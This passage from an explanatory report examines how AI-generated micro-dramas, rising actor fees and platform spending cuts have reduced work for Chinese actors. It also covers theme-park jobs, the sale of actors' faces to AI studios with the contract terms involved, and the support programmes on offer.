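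Rising costs were also hurting live-action drama. Zhang Pengfei, a partner in a Zhengzhou production company, told Huxiu that the cost of a serial had risen from about 200,000 yuan to between 1.2 and 1.5 million, and that an ordinary actor's daily fee could double within a week of a hit. Liu Zun said top actors were taking 40 to 50% of some budgets without producing more hits, and that AI only sped up a correction.

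Platforms cut their spending too. A serial that reached 50 million on Hongguo's popularity index used to earn its maker 1 to 1.5 million yuan, but now earns 400,000 to 600,000, according to Huxiu. According to an automatically generated summary of Caixin's June cover story, an internal review at the company found that its incentives were too broad, and the company set aggressive profit goals for 2026. Either could have led it to spend less even without Seedance.

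These causes are connected. High fees made actors the most obvious place to save money. A producer in Xi'an told Ma that cast salaries took more than 300,000 yuan of a budget of just over 400,000. Platforms can also drop their guarantees to live-action studios more easily when AI serials will fill their apps anyway.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of AI's share of the lost work. AI could account for more than the fall of about two thirds at Hengdian, since filming might have kept growing without it. Comparing genres would help, because if AI is the main cause, filming should have fallen most in fantasy and spectacle, which AI does well. Zhoutu's retreat to cheap rural stories is consistent with this. Its founder, Wang Huan, explained the move by saying that AI is better at two immortals arguing in the sky than at people arguing outside a village house. His company can film a family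 quarrel with real actors for less than 50,000 yuan.

### Theme parks, tourists and AI studios

Tourism is the best-documented alternative. Luo Xinyuan, 21, has played a martial-arts heroine at Hengdian's theme park since May. She told Chen Xi that she worked nearly 13 hours a day in the summer season, but felt more stable than when she was always worrying about the next role. A martial-arts park in Kaifeng took in 1.27 billion yuan in 2025, up from about 80 million in 2022. But there are too few of these jobs for the actors who want them, and state radio described long daily queues of actors waiting to audition at Hengdian.

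Hengdian also films tourists. For 388 yuan, a visitor gets a costume, make-up and a director, and stars in a short drama, often a famous scene from a palace serial. Yicai reported 70 to 80 bookings and shoots on the busiest day of the October holiday. Eighty bookings bring in about 31,000 yuan, a small fraction of an ordinary serial's budget. By late October there were only a little over ten bookings a day.

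Accounts of actors' new jobs barely mention voice work or motion performance for AI serials, though both would seem a natural step. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that the three-person team behind the AI thriller *The Inverse Zone* used software for basic voice work. Actors may also find less work in commercials, since generated performers are spreading from short dramas into advertising, according to China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026).

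Learning to make AI dramas is easier for directors and editors than for actors. Of about ten directors Li Jun knew who could switch, eight did, for roughly 30% less pay. Li learned the job in a day or two but turned it down because she preferred working with people. Former animators and cinematographers have also moved into AI production, according to Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026). Huxiu found that editors adapted well, while camera and lighting teams that tried AI production were slow and pulled out. A few actors have switched too, including Du Guanru, who already had some directing experience and now directs AI remakes of live-action serials.

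Pay for this work is falling quickly too. Tan Chen, a 21-year-old student with an AI production company, told McCarthy and Jiang that clients used to pay 1,000 yuan a minute and now offer as little as 150.

### Selling a face

Actors can also earn money by letting AI studios use their faces. The studios need many different faces, because generated ones tend to look alike and a serial may have 20 or more minor characters. The law requires consent to use a recognisable likeness, so many studios now pay for that consent.

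In June, the Zhejiang outlet Tide News reported that the actress Lin Min (a pseudonym) had been offered 500 yuan for a year's use of her face. She worked out that this was little more than one yuan a day and refused, saying she was afraid of coming across a drama and not recognising herself. IT Home's *AI短剧爆发带火“人脸授权”，普通人数字肖像价格约每部100元* (2026) cites CCTV's finding that one licensing platform charges about 100 yuan per video for an ordinary person's face and from 500 to several thousand yuan for a professional actor's, and keeps a share. Beijing News found faces on sale from 50 yuan, including some children's faces.

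Luo Haoyu, an actor in Zhengzhou, told Sixth Tone that his income had fallen from about 20,000 yuan a month to 5,000. He would have to appear in 150 videos a month at 100 yuan each to make up the difference, and more after the platform took its cut.

A contract has to settle at least four things:

| Issue | Terms on offer | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One serial, or any use the company likes | Which serials and kinds of role, and whether the buyer may alter the face or license it to others |
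| Duration | Usually a year or more, sometimes ten years or permanent | An end date, and what happens to serials already released |
| Money | A flat fee, or a share per serial | Whether a hit or a second use brings further payment, and who checks the figures |
| Withdrawal | Rarely mentioned | How to cancel, and when the company must delete the face data |

Zhang Peng, a cultural researcher at Nanjing Normal University, asked in November for clearer industry rules on the first three. The fourth may be the hardest. In a commentary on the news site Rednet, Deng Suixin asked whether a person can withdraw a licence, whether the data stays on the company's servers after a serial goes offline, and whether the company may train its next model on that data.

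The Civil Code partly settles the first of these questions. If a portrait licence has no clear term, either side can end it with reasonable notice. If it has a clear term, the actor can still end it for a good reason, but may owe compensation. Ending the licence helps with future serials, but it cannot easily remove a face from a trained model.

Actors who license their faces also risk having them sub-licensed. Some contracts contain inconspicuous clauses granting permanent, exclusive and transferable rights, according to 快科技's *一年500元授权一张脸* (2026). The first buyer can then resell the rights to a company the actor has never heard of. Alona, a foreign actress in Chinese micro-dramas, told Tide News that this was why she had never sold the rights to her face.

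Stars have much more bargaining power because their faces attract viewers. In April the streaming company iQiyi announced a library of more than 100 performers for AI productions, and several well-known actors publicly denied having signed any AI authorisation. Stars can also refuse unsuitable roles, demand a share of the profits and use lawyers to enforce their contracts.

Studios usually use an unknown actor's face for a background character. If the actor asks for more money, the studio can buy another face or generate one for almost nothing. Some agencies also include AI rights in the contract that newcomers must sign to be represented, so those who refuse can lose access to ordinary roles. The price is therefore low, and the 100 yuan paid for a whole serial is about what Shi earned for a morning of waiting and a few seconds on screen.

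Licensing their faces may still be worthwhile for actors with no other offers, and some actors hope that viewers will come to recognise them. But each licensed face also makes it easier for studios to fill crowd scenes without hiring extras.

### Replacement or a new division of labour?

Zhang Peng argues that AI will change how the industry divides its work more than it will replace human performance. Low production costs let small teams enter the business, and AI is especially well suited to fantasy. New forms such as customised advertising and interactive drama may also create work that people and software do together.

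There is some truth in this. One company told McCarthy and Jiang that a five-member team can make an ordinary 120-minute AI serial in about a week. If each of the roughly 441,000 AI titles of the first nine months had taken five people five days, they would have provided about 11 million days of work, equal to 40% of the direct labour over nine months at the average rate for 2025. The true figure is surely lower, since many AI serials are much shorter and some are made by one person, but it is not negligible.

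Very little of that work is acting, however. Oksana, 26, had back-to-back bookings in China until this year. She said many of the companies she knew had switched to AI and no longer filmed at all, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026). She has no bookings now, whether the shift is called "structural change" or "replacement". She is also "obsessed" with AI dramas and falls asleep listening to them. Shi prefers AI comic dramas to the live-action serials he appears in. Two viewers are weak evidence, but their tastes count against the assumption that audiences will soon tire of generated actors.

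Junlin, a 24-year-old actress who worked only seven days in June, told McCarthy and Jiang that AI "absolutely can't replace a real person" but that "it might be able to replace me."

Her distinction fits the evidence. Live-action drama has survived, and so has demand for its best-known actors. Many of the lost jobs belonged to newer and mid-level actors in mid-budget serials, which Xinmin Weekly found AI was replacing first. Zhang is probably right about acting as an art, but his argument is too optimistic as a forecast for the people who took up acting in 2024 and 2025. It also leaves open where future lead actors will come from if beginners can no longer learn on cheap serials.

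### What the support offers an actor

The live-action programmes help actors only through their employers. Hongguo pays its guarantees and bonuses to producers. Douyin's scheme, announced on 10 November, also pays producers, giving up to 100,000 yuan extra for a new live-action serial that sells well in its first 14 days. None of the measures in the NRTA's plan for quality micro-dramas pays performers directly or sets a minimum day rate.

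Some of the money reaches actors. Wang Jingyi, a producer who had no shoots in May, said things improved in June, when Hongguo launched its plan for 1,000 titles. Hongguo has also introduced revenue sharing for actors, according to the Peking University team, which does not say how many actors receive it or how much they get.

The sums are modest for a workforce this size. If half of Hongguo's 1.5 billion yuan went to performers, and the 239,000 main actors and extras of 2025 shared it equally, each would get about 3,100 yuan for the year. In practice, leads would take most of the money. According to Caixin's automatic summary, Hongguo invested 2.5 billion yuan in 2025, when it was funding production companies title by title. If the two figures are comparable, the support for live-action drama restores only part of the funding studios had before.

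The Peking University team recommended measures that would help actors more directly: standard contracts, guidance on pay, mediation of disputes, and social insurance that continues from one project to the next. An actors' association in Shangrao, a smaller filming centre, already offers free training and help with labour disputes (China Daily, 2026). Such help could be useful to Shi, who is still owed 800 yuan for a production from December 2025. The company has vanished, and he has only the WeChat nickname of the person who hired him.
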